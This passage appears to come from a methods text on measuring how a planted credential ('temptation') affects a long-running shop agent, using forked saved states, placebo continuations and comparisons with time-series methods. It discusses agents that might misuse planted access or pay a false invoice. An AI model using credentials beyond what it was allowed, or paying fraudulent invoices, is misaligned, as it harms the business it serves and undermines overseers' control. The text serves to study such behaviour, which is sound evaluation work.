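The saved copies matched the original state byte for byte, and five copies of each state agreed with one another in all 24 cases. But the software used a stream of random numbers to generate tool failures, and the saved state didn't record the run's position in that stream, so every copy started from the same wrong position. Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed this error, as would checking only the final results, which were the same in every continuation.

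If all copies share this fault, the comparison between those with and without the planted credential can still be fair, but the copies may no longer represent the run they came from. The researcher can check this by restoring a copy without any changes and comparing it with the live run. If the agent's model samples its words at random, the researcher shouldn't expect an exact match and has to compare the live run with the range of several unchanged copies.

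### The placebo continuation

The comparison is stronger when the researcher restores the run both with and without the change, because restarting the run could itself alter the agent's behavior. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) deleted one document that a search agent had read, reran the search from that point and attributed any difference from the original run to the document. It used a temperature of 0, but without reruns that keep the document, some of the differences could still come from the restart.

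Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, added the missing control. They study whether one model can find the decisive mistake in another agent's failed run and correct it with a single action. The software restores the state before the mistake, makes the new action and lets the agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action, which serves as a placebo. The score is:

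share of successes with the new action − share of successes with the original action

The placebo makes a big difference. When Canale and Soulis restored failed runs at random steps and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. If we compared continuations only with the original failures, we would wrongly attribute such successes to the correction. It is also important that the runs being compared start from the same step. In one example, the original action led to success in one of five continuations from step 43, but in three of five from step 42.

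The equivalent for the shop agent is a copy that goes through the same saving, restoring and restarting but gets no credential. If the researcher instead compared the restored copies that have the credential with the original run before block 41, or with an original that never stopped, an effect of the restart could be mistaken for an effect of the temptation. A third group that gets the decoy would then separate the effects of the restart, the surprise and the temptation.

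### When a fork can replace time series analysis

Forks are better than projecting a trend or weighting donors if the agent works in a closed simulation, the researcher can save all of its state, and the amount of computing is acceptable. They don't rely on a stable trend, and an outside event that the software simulates will reach every copy. I see little reason to use interrupted time series in that case, except to describe how the effect develops.

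Many long runs aren't closed, because they involve things like live websites that a researcher can't restore to an earlier state. *SecondChance* notes that repeating a finished continuation can go differently when a command depends on the network, and treats outcomes that depend on the difference as unverified. If 20 copies of the shop agent continued on the live internet, they could also place 20 orders for the same stock, and they could affect one another by buying a supplier's last items.

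People are even harder to copy. If the agent writes a different email to a customer, the customer's original reply may no longer make sense. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, warn against using recorded human behavior to infer unobserved responses. A language model can play the customer, but a simulated customer who always cooperates could make the agent seem more reliable than it is. If the fork uses simulated customers, it measures the effect of the temptation under those simulated conditions.

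Hosted models, which run on a provider's servers, may give different answers to identical requests. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model identical requests with the same random seed, the answers differed in all four comparisons. On a system they controlled, all 34 answers matched. Researchers using such a hosted model therefore can't rely on exact repetition, but they can still compare distributions of answers. Hosted models also change over time, as Canale and Soulis point out, so the researcher should run copies with and without the temptation at the same time. Any update then reaches both groups.

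The 20 blocks after the injection last ten days, so ten copies with the credential and ten without add up to 200 days of agent activity. If the researcher starts all the copies at the injection and runs them in parallel, they finish in ten days. Copies started two months later will have expired passwords and old prices.

A mixed design is often possible. To estimate the immediate reaction, the researcher could save the run when the agent opens the folder and let many copies continue for a few hours with simulated services. The live run would also continue, with a random injection time and donors, to measure what happens over the following days. Results from the copies would also help the researcher choose a delay or shape for the effect in the time series model.

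### The effect in this run and the average over continuations

Forks also answer a slightly different question. The analysis so far has asked about the effect in the actual run, while a group of forks estimates an average:

average effect from a saved state = average outcome of continuations with the temptation − average outcome of continuations without it

The average effect of the credential can differ from its effect in the original run. Suppose ten copies with the credential average 5.6% and ten without it average 5.3%, while the original run, which also had the credential, averaged 6.0%. The average effect is 0.3 percentage points. The effect in the original run might have been larger, or its rate might have been high over those ten days for reasons unrelated to the credential.

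To find out what the agent would have done in a particular run without the credential, the researcher would need to repeat that run with the same random draws and the credential removed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish claims about a single run, which require exact replay, from claims about averages, which require repeated continuations. Even exact replay is limited, because once the two copies have read different text, the same random number can lead to different words, so the shared draws gradually stop making the copies comparable.

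The randomization test for the injection time concerns the actual run, because Bojinov and Shephard treat all the run's possible outcomes as fixed and only the injection time as random. Interrupted time series and synthetic control also estimate the effect in that run, which is usually what an investigator wants after an incident. If the agent paid a false invoice in block 47, forks can show how often copies without the credential also pay it. If none of ten does, the true share could still be as high as 26%, so it takes many more copies to rule out that the agent would have paid the invoice anyway.

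Someone deciding whether to let such agents handle payments would care more about the average, ideally over more than one saved state. Huang and colleagues made their changes at nine points during each task. GPT-6 Astra's score for succeeding both with and without the change fell by 20 percentage points from the first three points to the last three, while Kimi-K2.6's rose by 2. A shop agent's reaction to a credential might differ just as much between day 5 and day 20, so it is better to divide the copies among several dates, and several runs if possible, than to make them all from block 41.
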